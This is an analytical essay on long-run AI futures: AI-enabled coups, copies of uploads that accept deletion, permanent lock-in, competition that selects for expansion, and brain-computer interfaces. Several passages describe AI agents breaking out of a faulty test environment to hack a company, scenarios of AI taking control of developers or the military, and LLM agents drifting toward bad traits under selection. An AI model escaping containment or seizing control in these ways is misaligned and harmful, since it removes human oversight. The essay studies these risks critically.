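AXRP's interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025) starts with coups that do not involve AI, which show why it matters how many people a plot needs. Suppose it needs 100 people and each has a 5 per cent chance of refusing or raising the alarm. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them go along is about 0.6 per cent. With five people, it is 77 per cent. Automation would therefore make human refusal a weaker check on coups long before it replaced everybody. In reality, people watch one another.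 The political scientist Naunihal Singh, in *Seizing Power* (2014), describes coups as coordination games in which officers tend to join the side they expect to win, so one visible refusal can lead to many more. Machines running the same software would either all refuse or all obey.

That uniformity could also protect people. If every military AI system reliably refused unlawful orders, a would-be dictator would find no corruptible officers in the army. Automation could weaken or strengthen the check, depending on whom the systems obey and whether anyone outside the leader's circle can find that out. Governments could also keep people in decisive posts and buy AI from competing suppliers. Seizing power would also take longer because data centres need electricity, spare parts and new chips, all of which people provide for now.

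AI systems acting for themselves would face the same material limits and would start without an army. Torres's *AI Almost Started World War III with China* (2026) recounts how a swarm of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, an American AI company, from a faulty test environment in July 2026. Ajeya Cotra, an AI researcher who investigated the incident, describes how a later swarm might gain control of an AI company and the development of its future systems, at a time when governments and armed forces fully depended on those systems.

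Steckler (2026), in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, doubts that such hacks foreshadow a military overthrow of governments, because seizing hard power is much more difficult than breaking into a computer. He still considers poorly controlled AI in military settings a large and present danger. His doubts are most convincing while soldiers control the weapons, but Cotra's scenario begins after armed forces have handed that control to AI. They may therefore disagree more about how much governments will entrust to AI than about what it could do.

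People who use AI to seize power could lose that power to the AI if it has aims of its own. A commenter on *AI-Enabled Coups* argues that coup plotters must trust the AI with the attempt and cannot easily have other people supervise it at the same time.

### Copies that accept death for one another

Uploads might provide a loyal workforce in another way. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) argues that copies of one upload could form a "superorganism", a group whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for shared aims, much as ants do for their colony.

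A copy might accept deletion if it holds a view associated with the philosopher Derek Parfit, that what matters in survival is that somebody with the right psychological connections carries on. Deleting a copy tonight and starting another from last night's backup would then be no worse than forgetting a day. Shulman cites a 2009 survey of philosophers about a teleporter that destroys a body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the traveller survives, and slightly fewer thought the traveller dies.

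Even a copy that regarded deletion as death might accept it for a cause. Shulman gives the example of a soldier who would die for her country, and who might do so a hundred million times if other copies could take up her projects. Whoever makes the copies needs to find only one such person, however rare they may be.

The copies' willingness to be deleted would make the group very productive. The operator could save an upload at its most alert, start a copy for each short task, and delete that copy before it tired. Shulman thinks this might increase output several times over on tasks that take less than an hour. The operator could also train thousands of copies in different ways and keep only the best. The same method would make the group loyal. The operator could test a saved version in staged situations, copy it any number of times, and replace each copy before experience changed its values.

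Shulman illustrates the military consequences with two powers that both have weapons of mass destruction. Either could destroy the other by striking first, but retaliation would kill 90 per cent of the attacker's population. Ordinary individuals would each face a 90 per cent chance of death. A superorganism would see these deaths as routine deletion on a larger scale and could replace the lost copies as it built new hardware. Growing back from a tenth of its former size would take a little over three doublings, or about ten weeks if the economy doubled every three weeks, which Shulman considers possible for a society of uploads.

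The example may underrate deterrence. A superorganism indifferent to its members' deaths would still have aims, and retaliation could defeat them by destroying chip factories, power stations and backups. To deter it, its enemies would have to threaten what it values, which might be harder to identify than a population's wish to live.

The economist Robin Hanson disputes the larger claim in *Shulman On Superorgs*. He observes that small groups share values much more closely than large ones, both in nature and in human organisations. Copies assigned to different jobs would learn different things, and it may be impossible to merge what they learned back into one mind. Resetting them all to a single version would keep them loyal but erase what they had learned. Hanson adds that contracts and property rights could achieve most of the same cooperation, since an upload could agree, before copying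 itself, to the terms on which each copy's life would end.

Hanson's objection is strong for an economy, which benefits from variety, but weaker for a police force or a garrison, where a ruler may give up some inventiveness in exchange for obedience. A regime could staff its security services with identical copies and leave the rest of society to trade.

### Making the position permanent

Tyrannies have usually ended because the ruler died, insiders turned on the regime, subjects rebelled, or a foreign power defeated it. The technologies that help someone take power might also prevent each of these outcomes. An upload does not age, and an AI system can keep applying the same instructions after the person who wrote them dies. Security staff would not become disloyal over time if the regime kept resetting them to a saved state. Shulman imagines enough copies to assign one watcher to every resident.

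Foreign rivals would disappear under what Nick Bostrom calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level. Shulman describes how one could form without conquest. Two distrustful states could each contribute copies to joint inspection teams, reset the teams regularly so they could not carry secrets home, and gradually extend the arrangement to the whole world. He notes that the same teams could enforce either a liberal democratic constitution or an appalling and permanent totalitarianism. People who agreed to the constitution might find it hard to prevent a later change to totalitarianism.

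Such a regime would be vulnerable because every copy shares the same blind spots. A deception that worked on one guard would work on all of them until the regime noticed. Its staff would also grow out of date as the world changed, and each update would bring back some of the risk of drift. Rigid rule might therefore fail eventually, but it could last a very long time if no competitor existed to exploit its weaknesses. Preserving several centres of power is a much better safeguard before this stage than after it.

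### Deciding what becomes of the rest

Past conquerors usually wanted the labour of the people they conquered, which gave them a reason both to exploit people and to keep them alive. This need for labour gave the conquered little protection. In *Conquest*, Winter relates that the Dominican priest Bartolomé de Las Casas described wholesale slaughter in Cuba, Mexico and Peru, and conquistadors who took pleasure in it. A victor with machines would have no use for forced labour, and so would lose one old motive for cruelty and one for restraint.

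Porter thinks that leaders with a decisive advantage would disarm rival nations but probably not exterminate them. They might strip everyone else of high technology and leave them to live as peasants, especially if the alternative seemed to be an endless arms race. Similarly, in Vernor Vinge's novel *The Peace War*, scientists and managers at an American laboratory discover a technology that lets them overpower the world's governments. They then forbid high technology to everyone else, supposedly to prevent humanity from destroying itself. Porter considers genocide by robot armies more likely than a small clique killing all of humanity, because it is closer to what people have done before.

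The owners of a growing machine economy might displace everyone else without hating them, because they had other uses for farmland and energy supplies. The temptation would be greatest while they were still confined to Earth. The planet receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's output, so once they had spread through the solar system, they would give up almost nothing by leaving Earth to holdouts. They would still need a reason to do so, and any goodwill might come too late for people who had lost their land in the first years.

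By this stage, little could stop the victor except its own values or promises it had already built into its machines. Human victors might not stay in charge for long. Porter expects people who dominate the world through AI to end up ruled by their own tools, like the sorcerer's apprentice, because machines would do nearly all the thinking behind each decision. In that case, the conquerors too would be gradually disempowered.

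### Would others fight first?

In the four stages so far, most people are assumed to wait while someone overtakes them. Torres (2026) questions that assumption in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* The "singularity" is the point at which AI surpasses people and begins to transform the world beyond their control. Torres argues that those who hope for a utopia run by superintelligent AI have not thought about how the transition from human rule would unfold. Torres says that nearly all of the world's 8.3 billion people do not want it, and that the few who do have a vastly disproportionate say over the future. Torres presents what follows as a hypothesis about what might happen, and supports only debate and persuasion.

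There is reason to take the premise seriously, though no poll could establish "nearly all." Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, also describes handing control to AI as extremely unpopular with the public but popular in AI circles around San Francisco. In *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* (2026), Torres had already accused AI companies of deploying dangerous technologies without the people's consent. If opponents believed that a handover was close and irreversible, some might conclude that they had to resist before it happened.

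Disagreement alone does not lead to war, however. A commenter on *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI* makes this point using the rationalist theory of war, which the political scientist James Fearon set out in 1995. Fighting destroys things that both sides want, so both would normally prefer some settlement to war. Suppose a leading power has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war, and each side would lose the equivalent of a tenth of what is at stake by fighting. The leader can expect 50 per cent from war and its rival 30 per cent, so any deal that gives the leader between 50 and 70 per cent leaves both better off than fighting would. A public that dislikes AI rule and a company that wants it could likewise settle on limits, and most people who oppose a technology never take up arms against it.

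Fearon's theory also explains why bargaining can fail when power is about to shift, a case that closely fits an AI race. If the leader's chance of winning will soon rise from 60 to 95 per cent, its rival knows it will have no credible threat left. The leader can promise to keep sharing, but nothing will hold it to that promise once it is that strong. The rival expects 30 per cent from fighting now and next to nothing later, so it may attack even though both sides would have preferred a lasting deal. War could start this way even if the two sides had identical values.

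So the reply is more convincing about a war between AI companies and the public than about a war between states. Governments have armies, and they may want superintelligence even if their citizens do not. *The Singleton Paradox* (Zweibelson, 2023) suggests that an AI singleton could end war or set off a catastrophic one between those who have it and those still trying to build it. The danger would be greatest when a rival could see the leader pulling ahead but could not check how large the lead was, or bind the leader to terms that would still hold after it won.

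## Does competition favour those who expand?

Competition favours those who expand if four conditions hold at the same time for long enough. Agents must differ, some of the differences must make them grow faster, their successors must keep those differences, and nothing can limit growth. Expanders would then come to dominate even if most people preferred comfort and nobody planned the result or won a war.

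### The selection argument

In a hypothetical city of uploads, almost everyone spends their income on pleasant virtual worlds, but a few residents buy more computers and run copies of themselves on them. The copies have the same tastes as the originals, so they spend their incomes the same way. After enough rounds of copying, most of the city's residents are people who like making copies, although nobody has changed their mind.

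Something similar may have happened when farming replaced hunting and gathering. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi points out that farmers got more food from the same land, so their societies grew larger and tended to win fights over territory. Hunter-gatherers had to move, die or take up farming. Early farmers were worse fed and more diseased than the people they displaced, so most people probably would not have chosen this outcome. Assadi uses the term "evolutionary future" for a future that competition produces in this way and that almost no one would have chosen.

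In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin listed what selection requires: variation, heredity, and differential propagation, in which some variants leave more copies than others. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) describes an experiment designed to meet these requirements. Twenty language-model agents sold answers to arithmetic problems, each working from a slightly altered version of the same instructions. When an agent went bankrupt, the experimenters replaced it with an altered copy of one of the five most profitable agents. The population developed undesirable traits that the market did not directly reward. This shows that selection can change the character of AI agents without anyone intending it, at least in a market built for the experiment. Outside the laboratory, developers decide which systems to copy, and they consider more than profit.

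Heredity is the condition that human societies meet least well. An ambitious founder may have idle children, and a company that once reinvested all its profits may pass to managers who prefer dividends. Exact copying would remove much of this drift, because an upload that loved growth could make a million copies that loved it just as much.

### How quickly a growth advantage adds up

Suppose expanders start with a share *s* of the population and grow at a yearly rate *g*, while everyone else grows at a rate *h*. After *t* years the expanders' share is:

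*s*(1 + *g*)ᵗ ÷ [*s*(1 + *g*)ᵗ + (1 − *s*)(1 + *h*)ᵗ]

The ratio of expanders to everyone else is easier to follow, because it changes by a factor of (1 + *g*) ÷ (1 + *h*) each year. If 1 per cent of the population grows by 10 per cent a year and the other 99 per cent grows by 2 per cent, that factor is about 1.078. The ratio starts at 1 to 99, so the two groups are equal in size once it has grown 99-fold, which takes about 61 years.

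| Year | Expanders' share | Size of the comfortable group (starting size = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1 |
| 30 | 9% | 1.8 |
| 61 | 50% | 3.3 |
| 90 | 90% | 5.9 |
| 122 | 99% | 11.2 |

The expanders would look like a small minority for the first thirty years, but sixty years later they would be nearly everyone. The comfortable group would still grow elevenfold over those ninety years. Its members would keep everything they owned at the start, but they would lose their majority and probably their ability to outbid or outvote anyone.

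The result depends heavily on the gap between the two rates. If the comfortable group grows by 9.9 per cent a year instead of 2, the ratio takes about 1,100 years to change by a factor of *e* (roughly 2.7), and a group that starts at 1 per cent needs about 5,000 years to catch up. No economy could grow at such rates for that long. A kilogram of machinery that grew by 10 per cent a year would outweigh the Milky Way in roughly a thousand years, and by then the ratio would have changed by a factor of only about 2.5. If both groups grew faster, the faster one would not benefit much, because they would also run out of available matter sooner.

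Even a large gap matters only if it lasts. Japan's economy grew by about 10 per cent a year in the 1960s, and if that rate had continued, it would now be far larger than any other economy. But much of the growth came from catching up with richer countries, and it slowed once Japan had done so. The selection argument is therefore strongest for traits that keep producing growth at every size, such as a steady willingness to reinvest or to make copies.

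### Bostrom's two scenarios

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) argues that evolution may not keep producing things worth having, even though it produced minds and culture. He describes two scenarios in which life could grow more complex and capable while everything people value disappears.

In the first, "The Mindless Outsourcers", uploads learn to separate mental abilities into modules and trade them. An upload that needs to do its accounts rents an arithmetic module instead of knowing arithmetic. It hires another module to put its thoughts into words, and eventually one to run its personal life. More efficient competitors gradually replace uploads that prefer to do these things themselves. The result could be an enormously productive economy with no conscious beings in it. Bostrom worries that nobody would be left to enjoy the wealth, though he doesn't object to machines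 replacing biological humans as such.

In the second scenario, "All-Work-And-No-Fun", beings remain conscious but lose most of what makes consciousness worthwhile. People enjoy jokes, dancing, friendship and sport because this inclination helped their ancestors. In a different environment, the fittest worker might be one that never stops and spends its life "improving the eighth decimal of some economic output measure".

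Many animals do apparently useless things, which may suggest that play is useful. A peacock's tail is useful as a sign of health because only a healthy peacock can grow and carry one. Human art and humour may partly serve the same purpose, by advertising qualities that are hard to see. Bostrom doubts that this would protect art and humour. Uploads that copy themselves have no mates to impress, and an auditor could inspect a mind directly, much as a bank lender looks at an applicant's account statements instead of their watch. Some extravagant displays also have little value in themselves. In the potlatch ceremonies of the Kwakiutl people in north-western America, for example, rival chiefs destroyed large amounts of their own wealth.

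Consciousness and pleasure disappear in these scenarios only if minds compete better without them, and nobody knows whether they do. In the talk *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) suggests that any mind able to model itself and its surroundings may be conscious to some degree. If so, competition could not remove consciousness without also removing intelligence. He is less hopeful about pleasure and beauty, and points out that missiles are efficient without being especially beautiful. Bostrom also grants that abilities might work best in bundles about the size of a human mind, if a language module had to fit the arithmetic module it worked with.

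### Why Bostrom concludes that someone must control evolution

Bostrom argues that humans are in an evolutionary disequilibrium, so present-day comfort does not refute these scenarios. A man who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate to every sperm bank that accepted him, but hardly anyone does. The Hutterites, a Christian community in North America that opposed birth control, averaged nine children per woman, which suggests how a population might change if inherited beliefs had time to spread. But Hutterite families have since become much smaller, so even a strict religious upbringing does not reliably pass on a preference for large families.

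Average income has risen for two centuries because economies have grown faster than populations. Bostrom expects copying to reverse this, since an upload population might double in days. If it doubled every week, there would be about a thousand times as many uploads after ten weeks, and an economy that had barely grown would have to support them all. A guaranteed income would soon bankrupt whoever paid it. Settling space would help only temporarily, because unlimited copying makes the population grow exponentially, while the territory that ships can reach grows far more slowly, even at the speed of light.

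Bostrom considers two ways to avoid the bad outcomes. The first is to prevent ruthless competitors from arising. Error-checking could stop accidental mutations in digital minds, but new characters would still emerge as minds learned, enhanced themselves and exchanged modules. Some people alive today would also make as many copies of themselves as they could. Keeping all such variants out would probably require a society in which nobody could experiment or change.

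Bostrom prefers to change which ways of life succeed. A government could tax outsourcing and subsidise minds that keep their inner lives, so that living well became a way to prosper. He doubts that individuals could achieve this by spending their own money on the lives they value. More efficient competitors might steal from them or get the law changed, their descendants might want other things, and each person would be tempted to leave the expense to others. A country could not do it alone, because it would be taxing its most productive activities while its rivals did not. He therefore concludes that only a singleton could control evolution.

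His conclusion is conditional, since he does not claim to know that evolution is heading towards either scenario. He also warns that a singleton might become an oppressive regime that never ends. His argument establishes that uncontrolled competition could destroy what people value, but not how large the growth penalty for a worthwhile life would be, and the arithmetic above shows how much depends on that.

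### Hanson's cheaper workers

Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, works through similar economics and likes the result much better. His example is an uploaded contract lawyer who has no strong feelings about whether more people like her exist. She lets others copy her as long as the copy would find life worth living. The copy can start work at once and repay a loan for its computer from its wages. It therefore makes sense to keep copying her until lawyers' wages fall to the lowest income she would accept.

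Suppose a thousand uploaded lawyers want at least $50,000 a year and another upload, equally good, will work for $5,000. Copies of her can take nearly all the work, and wages fall towards $5,000 even though 99.9 per cent of the original lawyers would have refused that pay. Competition therefore selects for her values as well as her skills. Hanson expects the most common uploads to value life even when it is hard or short, and to mind deletion as little as the copies in Shulman's superorganism would. Investors would speed this up by seeking out such people, because they would be the most likely to repay their loans.

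Hanson predicts that, over many generations, selection would favour whoever earned the best long-term return rather than whoever made the most copies. Uploads that copied themselves just for company would become numerous for a while, then run short of money. Selection would still leave room for leisure that improved work enough to pay for itself. In this account, successful expanders behave more like patient investors than the conquerors that the name "World Eaters" suggests.

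Hanson still welcomes the change because total wealth would rise as wages fell. People who owned shares or property, or had lent money to uploads, could stop working and grow steadily richer, and an upload that declined to copy itself could live almost indefinitely. Such people would leave "a rich but marginalized lineage". Hanson advises readers to spread their savings across many kinds of asset, and would rather tax uploads and compensate the losers than ban the technology. This is less reassuring for the many people who own little besides their ability to work. Hanson suggests letting them trade part of their future wages for shares in advance, but admits that political systems often fail to arrange deals that would benefit everyone.

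Hanson and Bostrom disagree partly about whose judgement counts. If the copies find their hard lives worth living, Hanson sees no reason to pity them for being poorer than the original. But the copies were selected because they would say their lives are worth living. Homer's lotus changed what the sailors wanted, while selection changes who is there to ask. In both cases, saying they are content is weak evidence that nothing has gone wrong.

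Hanson's scenario assumes that uploads arrive before human-level AI, which now looks unlikely because AI has advanced much faster than brain emulation. The argument about copying and wages applies to AI workers too. However, an AI system's owner collects its earnings and its developers shape its values, so there may be no equivalent of the lawyer who decides that another life like hers would be worth living.

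### What happens when constraints disappear

In his essay *Technology will destroy human nature*, Kaj Sotala generalises Bostrom's argument using the example of Spiegelman's monster, a viral strand that shrank from 4,500 genetic letters to 220 in 74 generations. Fish that live in dark caves similarly lose the sight they no longer need. Humans tell stories, form friendships and remain separate individuals partly because they have so far had no way to do otherwise.

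Sotala lists constraints that technology might remove. People cannot yet join their brains together, rewrite their own desires, hand all their thinking to unconscious programs, or copy the best worker a million times. Once they can, he expects competition to leave only minds that are no longer recognisably human. He doubts that a singleton could prevent this.

The ability to rewrite desires could lead in two opposite directions. Sotala imagines someone who has a bad day and adjusts their brain to feel slightly better, then finds a further adjustment more attractive, and so on to permanent bliss. This is a very short version of the Lotus-Eater path. Someone else could use the same technology to enjoy nothing except work and growth. Selection would favour the second person, so even if most people used the technology to become content, the population might still end up consisting of expanders.

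Spiegelman's experiment shows that useless traits can disappear. But an economy rewards many abilities besides fast copying, so the experiment is a limited guide to how far this would go, and it can't show which human traits will become useless.

### Expanding first and enjoying the results later

Agents might avoid being outcompeted by growing first and pursuing what they value later. Assadi credits Carl Shulman with this argument, made in 2012, against the assumption that wanting anything besides growth slows an agent down.

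Two civilisations might spread through space with self-copying probes, one wanting only to expand and the other wanting eventually to fill the galaxies with happy people. The second can build the same probes as the first and add an instruction to create happy lives once there is nowhere left to go. The probes already have to carry so much information about navigation and manufacturing that the instruction adds almost nothing. If it slowed them by one part in a trillion, they would fall behind by a hundredth of a light year over a journey of ten billion light years, which is far less than the usual distance between neighbouring stars. The expansion of the universe also puts most galaxies permanently out of reach, so the civilisations would run out of places to expand before the delay could add up.

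AI researchers call the general idea "strategy-stealing", because an agent with good aims can copy whatever works for its rivals. Carlsmith thinks it may fail against "locusts", his term for agents that value growth and consumption for their own sake. A locust might burn an entire galaxy to reach the next one 1 per cent sooner, which an agent that wanted to use the galaxy would not do. Two ordinary rivals in a wasteful race would both gain from a truce, but the agent could not persuade a locust to accept one, because the locust enjoys the race. Carlsmith adds that good agents may refuse to lie or exploit others, and may have to protect vulnerable humans while their rivals do not.

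How much this matters depends on unknown facts about fighting in space. If defenders have a strong advantage, an agent that arrives slightly late still keeps whatever it has reached. If attackers have the advantage, it must keep arming itself for as long as locusts exist. Carlsmith says he is unsure, and remarks on how confidently people tell him that defence will win.

Shulman's argument refutes the claim that competition must eliminate every value except growth. It helps a population on the Lotus-Eater path much less, because its members want their comfort now. They would have to live like expanders for a very long time before enjoying any of it, or leave the expanding to machines that could be trusted to keep their aims. The strategy also offers no protection to anyone in the expanders' way. A holdout could still lose their land to a probe factory, whatever its owners planned for the distant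 future.

### Civilisations that stop growing

In *Against the Empire*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković (2008) doubts that advanced civilisations would want to expand. He contrasts an "empire-state", which keeps spreading and using more resources, with a "city-state", which stays near its home star and uses what it has more and more efficiently. He thinks the city-state is the more likely outcome, mainly because he sees expansion as a biological habit. Animals spread into new territory because natural selection favoured ancestors that left many offspring. He argues that minds that no longer reproduce biologically have no reason to keep this motive, and that it is inconsistent to explain human conquest by evolution and then expect posthumans to keep conquering.

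Ćirković adds practical reasons to stay at home. Signals take years to travel between stars, which makes a scattered civilisation slow to think and hard to coordinate. A civilisation would not have to leave when its star ran out of fuel, because the dead star's gravity could provide at least ten times as much energy as nuclear fusion, which turns less than 1 per cent of a star's mass into usable energy. Expanding into inhabited systems would mean war, and a large military might turn on its own citizens.

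Ćirković also appeals to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why nobody has seen signs of alien civilisations. The typical Earth-like planet in the Milky Way is about 1.8 billion years older than Earth, so any expanding civilisations have had ample time to become visible. Efficient city-states would be hard to detect because they would give off little waste heat and few stray signals. He accepts that this evidence is not conclusive by itself. An empty sky is equally compatible with life being extremely rare, which is Carlsmith's guess.

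The argument may well describe most civilisations, but if 999 city-states stay at home and one civilisation expands, the expander ends up with nearly all the territory. Ćirković similarly doubts rival explanations of the empty sky because it is unclear that they would apply to all of the Galaxy's many habitable sites. His own explanation has the same difficulty. A mind without biological motives might still acquire a desire to expand in another way, and copying would then preserve it. He mentions that efficient neighbours might hold back a would-be empire, which is a better answer, but they would need to be strong enough to do it. The city-states of ancient Greece, which he offers as a precedent, lost their independence to Macedon and then Rome.

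### Selection for diversity, cooperation and usefulness

Competition does not always produce a single winner. The AI researcher Beren Millidge (2025), in *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, gives the example of plankton, which compete fiercely in water that is much the same everywhere yet include a huge variety of species. When one species becomes very common, others gain by evolving to exploit or resist it, and its advantage shrinks. Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection. In the worked example above, the expanders' growth rate would fall as their share rose. If it had dropped from 10 per cent to 2, the same as everyone else's, by the time they made up a third of the population, they would stay at a third.

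Millidge argues that competition also produces cooperation, because a group whose members help one another can defeat isolated individuals. On this view, kindness, loyalty and anger at cheats come from harsh selection, and AI systems that compete with one another might develop something similar. For this to work, he says, the agents need roughly equal power, repeated dealings, memories of who cheated, and something to gain from trade. An agent stronger than all the others combined would have no such reason to cooperate.

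This is a good objection to the prediction that one kind of expander takes everything, but it is less reassuring for comfortable people than it appears. The many species of plankton all survive because they compete well, and none has much to spare. A varied population of cooperating AI systems could still leave no room for anyone who contributes nothing.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that AI systems will not become expanders because they are selected differently from animals. Animals evolved to seize resources for themselves and their offspring, whereas people keep the AI systems that are useful to them. A drive to dominate would therefore be no more natural in an AI than in a domesticated plant.

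A mathematical model in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) suggests that whether selection favours AI systems that serve human interests depends on how accurately people choose which systems to help. People can help systems they like to multiply by repairing them after failures or giving them more resources. But a line of AI systems might use human resources without gaining anything from benefiting humans in return. In the model, if people direct their help too inaccurately, selection does not favour systems that serve human interests at all, even when the systems cannot repair themselves. The simulated market also suggests that selection for usefulness can fail, since its agents acquired bad traits even though they earned their income by answering customers' questions. Such selection may keep AI harmless as long as people can tell which systems are helping them, but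 that becomes harder as the systems take on work that people no longer understand.

### Limits on competition

Assadi focuses on the condition that nothing limits growth, and identifies three things that could limit it. A world government could ban practices that bring an advantage but that nobody wants. Separate powers could agree to do the same, as countries did when they phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that a society could ignore its competitors.

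He turns this into a lower bound on the probability of an evolutionary future:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

Someone who put the three probabilities at 70, 60 and 50 per cent would have to accept at least a 21 per cent chance that humanity will not choose its future. These numbers are only illustrative, and Assadi recommends none of his own. He argues that people can dismiss the danger only if they are very confident that at least one of the safeguards will exist.

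The calculation assumes that an evolutionary future is inevitable without all three, but this may be wrong. If agents with other aims can grow at 99 per cent of the expanders' rate, competition might change little before everyone runs out of room, even if no government, agreement or defences restrain it. The bound would then be too high. It is more convincing where growth rates differ greatly, as they would between people who consume everything they earn and people who reinvest most of it.

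Modern experience is a poor guide to how strong the pressure will be. Assadi notes that societies now keep many habits that put them at a disadvantage, partly because they are rich enough to afford them and partly because technology changes before the most competitive institutions can spread. Both conditions could end if growth stopped and technology stabilised. But AI systems that do not age and can correct copying errors might preserve a society's chosen values far more reliably than books or children do.

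Of the three safeguards, only strong defences would let a comfortable society keep its way of life without persuading others to stop growing. Its share of the world would still shrink, but nobody could take what it already had. Assadi suggests the Andaman Islanders of the Indian Ocean as a possible precedent. The sea kept farming peoples away from them for thousands of years, until outsiders had ships that could reach the islands.

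## Can people keep pace by merging with machines?

Merging with machines probably would not let people keep pace with AI for long. A faster connection to a computer does not make the brain think faster. Uploaded minds might think faster, but they will probably arrive only after AI has overtaken everyone. Some influential people, including people who run AI companies, still hope that a merger could protect humanity.

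### The case for merging

In *The Merge* (2017), Altman argues that two species that both want to dominate the planet will come into conflict. He thinks superhuman AI is coming unless humanity destroys itself first. People could then serve as its "biological bootloader", named after the small program that starts a computer and is then no longer needed. Or they could merge with the machines into one team whose members care about each other, which he calls "probably our best-case scenario".

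Elon Musk, who founded Neuralink in 2016, bases his argument for merging on speed. At a conference in Dubai in 2017, he said that computers exchange a trillion bits a second while a person typing on a phone manages about ten, and concluded that people would have to merge with machines to avoid becoming irrelevant. Vance reports in *The Merge*, a profile of Noland Arbaugh for *Life* magazine, that Musk believes humans and machines will become one.

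Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, makes a more cautious case in *Humanity's Next Leap*, an early 2024 essay in Hyperdimensional. He expects everyone to command AI workers equivalent to a company of ten people, then a hundred, then a thousand, and doubts that an unaided mind could follow what they do. Writing changed what people could think because it let them look at a long chain of reasoning instead of holding it in memory. Ball hopes that earphones or headsets that read brain activity could do something similar. He admits nobody knows whether this would be enough, and that a better screen design might work just as well.

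He also expects people who merge to outcompete those who do not, "perhaps comically so", and wants governments to protect people who opt out. Even a successful merger might therefore defend only those who take part.

All three versions work only if the link raises a person's abilities enough to matter, the brain still contributes something useful once linked, and the person stays in control of the combination.

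### What an interface adds

Neuralink has implanted its experimental device in more than 30 people, according to Silverman in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*. In late November 2026 the company announced that American regulators had approved its first pivotal trial, the kind of study that can support an application to sell a device. People with ALS, a disease that gradually paralyses the body, may be eligible.

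Few people have brain-computer interfaces, but the number is growing. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) put Neuralink's total at 21 users in January, and The Debrief reported in 2025 that fewer than 100 people worldwide had brain-computer interfaces. In The Debrief's *Neuralink reaches 21 patients*, the head of a rival company interprets Musk's promise of "high-volume" production as hundreds of implants a year, rising to the low thousands and perhaps eventually to tens of thousands. At 10,000 implants a year, reaching a million people would take 100 years.

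Patients have gained a great deal from brain implants. Before his operation, Arbaugh moved a cursor by tapping a screen with a stick held in his mouth. Within months of the operation, Neuralink reported that he could select squares on a grid at 8 bits a second, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. That was a record for a brain implant, but the company's engineers scored higher with a mouse.

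Implants that decode attempted speech have also become much faster. In 2023, teams at Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco reached 62 and 78 words a minute with patients who could no longer speak intelligibly, compared with around 150 in ordinary conversation. Moran (2026), in *Brain implants are beginning to move from science fiction into clinical trials*, reports that people now use such systems at home at speeds approaching conversation. These devices restore abilities that most people already have, so a healthy person would gain little from an implant that let them type as fast as they talk.

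Interfaces may level off near the speed of speech because people can't produce information much faster. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025), the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimate that human behaviour carries only about 10 bits a second. A fast typist produces 120 words a minute, or roughly ten characters a second, but English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit. They find similar rates for speech, video games and solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded. The senses take in about a billion bits a second, so the brain discards nearly all of it. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk would also communicate through an implant at about 10 bits a second, which a telephone can already match.

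The neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski object that this figure leaves out most of what the brain does. Someone carrying a full cup over rough ground, for example, makes constant fine corrections without thinking about them. Their objection is a good reason not to treat 10 bits a second as the capacity of the whole brain. It gives less support to Musk, because a person directing an AI needs to convey decisions, and keeping a cup level involves very few of them.

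Ball suggests a way around the limit. An essay that someone wants to write may exist in their mind as a web of connections, some of them unconscious, and an AI that could read the whole web might write the essay in seconds. No device comes close to this. Neuralink's electrodes sit in the part of the brain that controls movement, and according to Aleph's *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026), 1,000 electrodes can capture at most 0.001 per cent of the brain. Even that figure is too high, because it would mean 860,000 neurons, or 860 for each electrode, and an electrode usually picks up only a few.

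Aleph is one of several companies trying to see more of the brain without opening the skull. It sends ultrasound through the bone to map blood flow, which increases where neurons are active. This could cover a large part of the brain, but blood flow responds a second or more after the neurons fire, too late to follow a quick thought. Merge Labs, which Altman co-founded, plans to combine ultrasound with molecules that interact with neurons. It has raised $252 million from OpenAI and others, according to Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take*. AI is improving far faster than Merge Labs expects to progress. The company expects the move from research to products to take decades, according to Hypebeast's *OpenAI Leads $252 Million USD Bet on Sam Atlamn's Merge Labs*, which summarises its launch announcement.

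### The slow human step

Even with a perfect interface, a person would still think at the speed of a brain. Suppose people spend five days of a 100-day project making decisions. If AI did everything else instantly, the project would still take five days, so it could become at most 20 times faster.

More generally, let *h* be the fraction of the original time that the human step takes, and let AI do the rest *k* times faster. The whole project then speeds up by a factor of:

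1 ÷ (*h* + (1 − *h*) ÷ *k*)

As *k* grows, this approaches 1 ÷ *h* but never exceeds it. Engineers call the formula Amdahl's law, after the computer scientist Gene Amdahl, who made the same point in 1967 about computers with many processors.

| Human share of the original time | AI does the rest 10 times faster | AI does the rest 100 times faster | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times | 2 times |
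| 20% | 3.6 times | 4.8 times | 5 times |
| 5% | 6.9 times | 16.8 times | 20 times |
| 1% | 9.2 times | 50 times | 100 times |

An interface raises the limit only by shortening the human step. If people spend a tenth of their five days typing and reading and the rest thinking, a perfect interface saves half a day, and the limit rises from 20 times to about 22. People could also raise the limit by giving up more of the decisions. If they kept 0.1 per cent of the work, the limit would be 1,000 times, but a project that used to take a thousand hours would include one hour of human judgement.

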